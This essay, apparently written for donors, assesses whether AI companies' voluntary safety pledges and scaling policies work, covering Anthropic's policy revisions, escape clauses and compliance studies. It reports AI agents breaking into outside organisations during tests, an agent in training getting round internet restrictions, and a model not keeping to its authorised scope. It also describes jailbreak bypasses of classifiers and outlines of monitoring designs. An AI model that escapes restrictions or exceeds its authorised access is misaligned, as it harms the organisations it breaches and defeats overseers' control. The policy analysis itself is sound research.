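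A company can also respond to an embarrassing record by changing the rule. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the first year in its public log of changes to the policy. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. After the late tests, it extended the permitted interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether such a change corrects a bad rule or excuses a failure to follow it.

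### Jailbreaks: the apparent success

Anthropic used to group the protections it required into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, had one standard for preventing misuse of a model and another for preventing theft of its weights. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, when it judged that it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low.

Anthropic had published a plan for the misuse protections in October 2024, with four layers:

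- Access controls give a less restricted model only to customers whom the company has vetted.
- Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, read each request and check the answer as the main model produces it.
- Slower monitoring looks for misuse that the classifiers missed. In one possible design, a cheap model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.
- When monitoring or an outside tester reveals a new jailbreak, staff patch it and retrain the classifiers.

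Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the main filtering technique, largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. He is much less certain that the effort was worthwhile. The researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and the company might have done better to protect a wider range of topics less strongly. He also does not rank help for novice weapon-makers among the worst dangers from AI. He sees the case mainly as proof that a published policy can make a company finish a difficult job.

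Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the work of protecting models against jailbreaks was finished. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that roughly ten hours of effort would jailbreak any model. He thought the protections would be a minor inconvenience to somebody seriously trying to build a biological weapon, who would spend far longer than that on the rest of the project. He accepted that nobody had published an easy "universal" jailbreak, one that works for almost any question. The UK AI Security Institute had described a way to produce one, but it took many months. Habryka thought an attacker would only need jailbreaks for particular questions, though he added that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the subject.

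Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's main example involved sarin, a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had explicitly excluded from these protections at the time. One of the testers behind the example agreed and apologised for missing the footnote that said so. But the same testers had later got past the biology filters too. In about 40 hours of work they found a general method, which they reported and Anthropic patched. Other commenters pointed out that someone who sends many failed requests is easier to catch, and that a novice may not be able to tell a working recipe from a plausible fake.

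The protections probably do more against amateurs than against organised groups. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with only a basic technical background. A delay of 40 hours means little to a well-funded group with its own specialists, but it may defeat a novice who cannot find a jailbreak alone, at least until a specialist publishes one. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry eventually be able to stop well-resourced attackers from reliably jailbreaking their models, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

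### Security: the mixed result

The ASL-3 security standard also prompted a concerted effort across the company. Karnofsky writes that this effort went mainly into a handful of measures, above all "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so limiting the transfer speed makes them harder to steal.

The original plan was much broader. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 areas of work, from updating employees' computers to planting fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. Karnofsky now worries that by concentrating on theft of the weights, Anthropic neglected the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that would help against all sorts of attack. He takes some of the blame, because he had argued for protecting the weights before he understood how hard it is to keep them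 from the strongest attackers. He still thinks the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, and that it was good for the company to hire and build up its security capacity.

Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with permission to use the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, in which case Anthropic could probably have met it without the controls on outgoing data.

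On 14 May 2025, the same month it adopted the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision, and the new wording may have been closer to what its security team had always intended. But when a company narrows a standard just as it has to meet it, the standard looks like a description of what the company has already managed to do.

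### ASL-4: the failure

The next level was harder to meet. Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in much detail, but staff generally understood that the company would eventually have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. This would apply once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would gain such abilities within two years.

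Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He cites a RAND report that describes SL5, its highest security level for model weights, as impossible at present and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Because the target was unreachable, it gave staff little help in choosing what to do next. They could attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of money and effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

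The target also made it harder to be honest about risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down or pause, which could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the protections were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

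Outsiders cannot check that, and the decisions were becoming less clear-cut. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous version. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.

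A LessWrong commenter called aysja thought that the pressure on staff to play down danger cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. In aysja's view, Anthropic had discovered this pressure and responded by removing the consequence of admitting danger. The conflict between safety and commercial success would remain, and the company would now be free to release more dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that he was describing a psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, not one imposed by executives. That answers the charge of misconduct, but either kind of pressure can lead a person to misjudge a model.

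### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. Strong protection against jailbreaks turned out to be both. The ASL-3 security standard was achievable but not very ambitious under a lenient reading, and ambitious but hard to achieve under a strict one. The goals for the later thresholds were far from achievable.

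The early policies set goals based on what it would take to make a given risk low, and nobody chose those goals for their difficulty. Karnofsky supported this approach because he expected companies to object to anything impossible, and because he thought some of the goals might become easier as technology advanced. For the other goals, he hoped that companies could at least agree on what was desirable and start work, and would "figure something out" if dangerous models arrived before regulation did. He did not expect people to treat the result as a rigid promise that Anthropic could hardly revise.

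He adds that a target should be robustly beneficial, meaning that the company is unlikely to regret it. An unreasonable requirement can lead staff to satisfy the wording while ignoring the purpose. It can also take up the time of the people who care most about safety, since they often do the work it creates. He wants policies to reduce risk as much as possible per unit of "business pain", partly because a policy that burdens the company heavily and achieves little will turn people against safety measures in general.

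Donors should be careful with this conclusion, because company managers are the main source of information about what is achievable and have a reason to underestimate it. A target they consider comfortable may describe work they would have done anyway, in which case the pledge has changed nothing. A goal that no company can reach alone may also be the correct one. If keeping the risk low requires security against states, a more modest target will not keep it low, even if it improves morale. Karnofsky accepts this, and thinks only regulation could close the gap.

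### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic removed that language in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the world could be less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace.

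| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Pause, subject to an escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| Misuse for chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at higher thresholds | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A safety case required at the level of an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument" for safety recommended to the industry, at a much higher level |
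| Goals for new safety work | Whatever the next threshold required | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Public account of risk | Documents on individual models | A Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months |

Karnofsky wanted to separate three functions that the old thresholds had combined. The recommendations now set out what would make AI safe worldwide, the Risk Reports contain the assessments of danger, and the Roadmap puts pressure on the company to act.

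The Risk Reports cover every model Anthropic offers to the public, as well as internal models that could add significantly to certain risks. In each report, the company must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the danger. Williams and Freund note that no other frontier company publishes its reasoning about such decisions in a structured way. Anthropic must also admit any failure to meet its Roadmap goals.

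Some of these goals would be difficult to fake. Anthropic says it will collect records of all critical activity in its AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. Other goals were easier, and Anthropic had met two of them by 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect. It had launched some ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them, which will be a better test.

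Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Under Version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. Progress multiplies, so doubling the pace squares a year's improvement. If developers would normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, they would have to achieve about 81-fold.

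The policy requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it requires one only at this threshold, and only if Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers cannot properly judge the conclusions. The company says it aims for regular reviews sooner. In the meantime, it gives the complete reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

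### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka thinks it did. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to a mast", and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Some said they were prepared to pause if they could not defend the weights against state-backed hackers. He told them that this level of security was out of reach and that Anthropic would weaken the requirement before it applied. By his account, they dismissed his view partly because he lacked credentials in computer security.

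Habryka's main written example is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic had not read it. After Anthropic changed the policy, Hubinger said that he had only been describing its contents and had not claimed that it would stay the same. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

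Karnofsky pointed out that few people had specified who promised what, or which decisions depended on those promises, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. Thomas was more willing to accept blame. He said that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and he called this poor judgement, including his own. He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. Since he had reason to defend his employer, his admission is better evidence that Anthropic misled people than any single quotation.

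Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should still answer for having made the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, takes much the same view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but thinks the company has made it harder for people to trust it and for AI companies and governments to cooperate. In his view, Anthropic now has only statements of intent, not commitments, and its employees should stop using the word "committed".

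Mowshowitz also sees a problem for the forcing function. Fear of an angry reaction enforced the old policy, but Karnofsky complains that people treated the policy as sacred and any loosening of it as dishonourable. If outsiders learn to accept each revision calmly on its merits, as Karnofsky would like, missing a target will be less embarrassing. Karnofsky answers that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still give staff a strong incentive, and that specific, realistic goals will make up for some of the lost threat. He compares this to running, where he gets a faster time by trying to beat his personal best than by trying to break the world record.

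The success with jailbreaks cannot settle this argument, because Anthropic had announced the goal publicly and its policy also implied that it would hold back its models if it failed. The Roadmap relies on publicity alone, and it will be easier to judge once Anthropic faces a goal that would delay a profitable product. Karnofsky himself says he cannot be confident the Roadmap will work.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a different concern, quoted by Mowshowitz, about losing the old thresholds. Crossing one was supposed to be a single event that stopped development and alerted everyone. Without them, danger may rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic has replaced them with Risk Reports, but Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause as much alarm as a pause.

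Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably after looking closely at the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which they think make the company more open. They worried less than other critics about losing the commitment to pause, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on its escape clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest policy to one the company will not follow. But they see no reason why Anthropic could not have promised more within its own control, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases its most capable models. They also note that the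 company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### Whether pledges change other companies

There is far less evidence from elsewhere. The best is a talk by Painter (2025), *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, based on his work advising many companies. He said he had seen these policies lead companies to hire people and devote attention and money to security and safety that they would not otherwise have provided.

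Painter's explanation differs a little from Karnofsky's. Managers tend to see the teams that build more capable models as essential to the company, and safety and security as optional. An if-then commitment shows them that missing protections could one day delay the next model, which gives them a commercial reason to hire safety and security staff early. This works only if they believe the company would actually wait. If Painter is right, Anthropic's decision to drop the pause weakened the forcing function more than Karnofsky thinks.

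Painter named no companies and gave no figures, and METR had invented the policies whose success he was describing. He also reported that a company's size can limit what the policies achieve. Some developers have fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off its research. A target that is ambitious but achievable for Anthropic could be impossible for a company of that size.

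Neither Habryka's talk nor Karnofsky's essay shows what a framework changed at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Habryka believes that developing these policies was the main focus of both companies' safety teams in 2024, but he was speaking from memory and as an outsider. Even if he is right, staff can spend a year on a policy without making the products any safer.

A pledge may have less effect at some companies. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that most of the impact of such policies depends on employees who take them seriously. If a company has made a commitment only to look good, he expects the commitment to have little or no effect and to disappear as soon as it becomes burdensome. He thinks outside pressure might persuade such a company to hire people who care, but only if critics look at what the company does as well as what it has written.

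## Whether companies keep their pledges when rivals do not

A company whose staff take its policy seriously still has to decide what to do when a competitor ignores the same danger. The company loses money and customers if it holds a model back, and doing so may protect nobody if the competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

### The competition problem

Suppose companies A and B have each built a model they cannot yet make safe, and each can hold it back or go ahead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and danger.

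| Outcome | A | B in a prisoner's dilemma | B as an eager challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A holds back, B presses on | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A presses on, B holds back | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both press on | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains a point by pressing on, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B presses on. The same is true for B, so both press on and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

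Pledges to hold back change this only if breaking them carries a penalty. If each company would lose more than one point by breaking its pledge, through fines, damage to its reputation or staff departures, both hold back. If only A would lose that much, A holds back alone and gets 0 points while B gets 4.

A could instead promise to hold back for as long as B does. If B believes this and can see what A is doing, B can expect 3 points for a truce or 1 for a race, so it holds back. A conditional pledge can therefore achieve more than an unconditional one, provided that the competitor prefers a truce to a race.

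Karnofsky doubts that every competitor would. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. The last column of the table describes such a company. A truce would leave it in second place, so it prefers a race, whatever A promises. Only a penalty of more than three points would reliably make it hold back.

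He also expects that a company that paused alone in 2026 would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its competitors would raise money and hire people more easily. He thinks the leader in a race can propose a draw more credibly than a company that has dropped out. But he declines to name the eager challengers, so readers can't check that they exist.

His argument also treats competitors' attitudes as fixed. A pledge is partly meant to influence other companies before its maker has to decide whether to keep it, and it can do that only if they believe it. Competitors had little reason to plan around a pause by Anthropic if they never expected one. The race of 2026 therefore cannot show what a more believable pledge would have achieved in 2023.

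Anthropic officially justifies its new policy by citing a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but slowing down alone would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real and argue that Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for regulation. If Karnofsky is right, regulation matters even more, because only a law will restrain a challenger that is eager to press ahead, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma both want the bargain that a law would enforce.

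### A model in which pledges work

In theory, pledges can solve the dilemma. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two teams racing for a large prize over about 100 rounds of development. A careful team spends a little on safety each round and moves at normal speed. A reckless team spends nothing on safety and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

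Suppose a reckless team moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one and has a 60% chance of disaster. With the paper's other standard values, two careful teams earn about 51 points each per round, and two reckless teams earn about 31 each. When a reckless team races a careful one, the reckless team earns about 61 and the careful team earns less than 1, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

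More generally, if a reckless team moves *s* times as fast as a careful one, the teams are collectively better off being careful once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But they tend to choose care unprompted only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If a reckless team moves one and a half times as fast, the dilemma arises when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

Han and colleagues then let the teams agree in advance to be careful, with the agreement binding only if both accept. If one team breaks it, either the other team or an outside institution slows the offender down, though a team that punishes its opponent also loses some speed. Teams that refuse to sign are free to be reckless. In the simulations, a population of 100 players gradually copied whichever strategies earned the most.

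At the lower end of the dilemma zone, most players came to sign the pledge, keep it and punish those who broke it. At higher levels of risk they were careful without signing, and at low levels they openly refused to sign and took risks. An alternative scheme that punished every reckless team, whether or not it had signed, sometimes suppressed risk-taking that was worthwhile under the model's assumptions. Pledges avoided this problem, but some players who broke them survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the punished.

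The signatories who punished cheats were as reckless as anyone else when they raced an opponent that had not signed. The model therefore supports conditional pledges backed by penalties, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that these resemble law more than ordinary voluntary standards. The model also assumes that somebody can detect a broken promise, which people outside an AI company often cannot do.

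The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the reckless team, which loses its winnings, and this assumption matters even more for catastrophic risk. Reckless racing therefore counts as socially desirable up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If the model included harm to the public, the dilemma zone would begin at a much lower risk, and companies would need stronger penalties to keep their word. Extra competitors also make matters worse, because the zone in which teams are careful without prompting disappears as the number of teams grows.

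Companies do face some consequences for breaking a real pledge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, written after the Seoul summit, argued that companies could violate their frameworks without serious repercussions, but a reader who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries thought this too simple. A company that abandons a pledge looks untrustworthy to the public, regulators and its own staff. It may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the pledge to sell a product, or for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures.

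These pressures can delay a company's retreat from a pledge without preventing it. Karnofsky began pushing for Anthropic's new policy in February 2025, and the company took a year to adopt it. It then dropped its commitment to pause, even though it knew there would be a reaction.

### Escape clauses

METR anticipated the competition problem in its 2023 post and suggested a clause for companies that feared careful developers would stop while careless ones rushed ahead. Under this clause, a company could continue only if it believed that the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

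Companies wrote their own versions:

| Policy | When the company may relax its protections | What it says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and present its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, second version | When a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
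| OpenAI, 2025 | When a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and check that it adds little to the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | When its model adds little to the risk from competitors' models | No specified method for weighing this |

The early Anthropic clause, which Williams and Freund quote, described using AI to defend the world against a reckless developer. OpenAI's version covered ordinary competition, since any serious competitor with weaker protections could trigger it. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level if it made an adjustment, but Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the company published it.

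*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Google DeepMind's previous framework had no such provision. It also noted a similar idea in Meta's framework, where a threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable the harm. If another company has already released a model that can enable the same harm, Meta's threshold may never apply.

These clauses rely on marginal risk, the amount by which one model adds to the danger from some baseline. That can be reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if terrorists can already get the same advice from a competitor's. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, each 10% riskier than the one before. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times as high as at the start, though each increase was small. *Open Problems in Frontier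 AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, argues instead that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Both concerns can be valid, because a company can be right that it would gain nothing by stopping alone while the industry as a whole takes risks that no government would accept.

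METR's clause would at least have made the danger public, but Karnofsky now thinks it was written with too much confidence in what tests could show. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic was already in it when it adopted its ASL-3 protections, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. He doubts that anyone would have acted if Anthropic had announced that its work was unsafe, and he fears that other companies would have learned from the announcement to discard their own commitments when they became inconvenient.

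A company may also find it hard to tell whether an escape clause applies. Karnofsky points out that developers know little about one another's protections or about the models that competitors use only internally. A company under commercial pressure can therefore make convenient assumptions about both.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy used to start with strong future protections and let the company weaken them if competitors did less. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to use that clause. The policy now starts with weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both arrangements are conditional, but they could lead to different results. Two companies that start with strong protections can both keep them, but two that start with weak ones may each wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen theirs.

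Anthropic also promises in the new policy that if it has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. This might break the deadlock. The policy also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. That makes it harder for Anthropic to proceed quietly, although both bodies are part of its own governance.

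### What compliance studies have found

The most detailed test of whether companies keep their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. Two researchers separately scored every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

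The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies did best where compliance was easy or profitable. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92.2%, but many companies satisfied those indicators automatically because they made no audio or image models. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

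Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with 11 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. If the individual scores are correct, the lower figure must be right, because with three indicators, 11 companies on zero and none on full marks, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have done so, and it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score does not show that the pledge changed anything, since the company might have done the same work anyway. The study is better evidence that the White House secured promises without arranging any way to check them.

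The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because each company had promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Eight signatories had not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The missing frameworks had no obvious effect on the companies that published theirs, but publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

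A company may also adopt a safety framework without following it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observed that outsiders often could not tell whether companies were following their frameworks, and proposed independent reviews, which Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission. Anthropic's reviews covered whether it had followed the required procedures but not whether its decisions were sound, so a company could follow the procedures, make a bad decision and still pass.

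*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated the written frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, so it is difficult to say that any of them has exceeded its limit.

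Two companies changed their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2025, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it had dropped the promise and changed "would" to "may" throughout much of the text. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly as a doubling of the pace of progress, but replaced the doubling with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies kept their internal standards and only simplified what they published.

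Another reason to compare companies carefully is that, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in AI. Smaller developers may have better policies, but it is also easier for them to promise to restrain dangerous models if they do not expect to build any soon.

### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry has a much longer record with voluntary pledges. Its American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on pollution, accidents and the handling of chemicals. But for many years they faced no compulsory outside inspections or serious penalties for ignoring the codes.

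Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

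The same two economists found a different effect on accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that the programme cut them by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms other people.

If this explanation is right, AI companies will protect secrets that competitors want to steal more reliably than they will prevent harm to strangers. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI industry has fewer companies to watch and many of its employees care deeply about catastrophic risk. But Responsible Care shows that an industry can respond to a disaster with a detailed programme and still miss one of its main aims.

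### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Karnofsky predicted that a written policy like Anthropic's would not lead any frontier company to pause or significantly slow AI development while its competitors continued.

A written threshold helped to stop some work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capability, and in May OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber-attacks. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

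But OpenAI was also dealing with a July incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber-security test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the changes OpenAI announced on 18 August to both this breach and the finding about Astra. It also described growing scrutiny of AI companies whose models had escaped their test environments. The threshold, the incident and outside pressure all pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so it is impossible to say which would have been enough alone.

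The delay was short. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) for its latest models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Meanwhile, the company was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold.

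An incident caused the next pause more directly. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a more open-ended restriction than the one in August.

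OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was a failure of behaviour, whereas capability thresholds mainly concern what a model can do. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons, but not that a capability threshold caused this decision.

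Anthropic also slowed some of its work after incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its policy no longer included a general commitment to pause, so the old thresholds cannot explain the decision. Other work continued, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it published the post.

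By early October, Karnofsky's prediction had mostly held, because the restriction most clearly tied to a written threshold lasted only weeks. His argument had focused on policies and competitors, but incidents did the most to slow companies down. A break-in is much harder to dispute than an ambiguous test result. It also exposes the company to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers, so stopping may be in its commercial interest even if competitors continue.

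The chief executives then began to discuss slowing down together. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. No written threshold required either promise, and both came after a summer of incidents and public criticism.

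Altman's reply is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the race, since a leading competitor answered a pledge with one of its own. But the two companies matched only the least demanding promise. Neither agreed to delay a model if the other did, which is the commitment that would matter in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved its own model. These launches show that OpenAI was holding back without a mutual pause, but they do not prove that either company was exploiting OpenAI's troubles, since both had probably planned their launches well in advance.

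## What money spent on evaluations buys

Incidents slowed AI companies down more clearly than test results did in 2026, which counts against funding tests. But making a company stop is only one use for an evaluation. A result can trigger a company's own commitment, as partly happened with OpenAI's Critical threshold in August. It can show governments and the public how dangerous the best models are, even if no company has promised to act on it. Outsiders can also use evaluations to check a company's claims about its own models.

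A donor who funds tests meant to trigger companies' safety rules loses most of the benefit if the companies rewrite those rules. Tests meant to inform governments don't have this weakness, but they achieve nothing until somebody in power wants the information. Checking a company's claims can work without political will, provided the company gives the checkers access.

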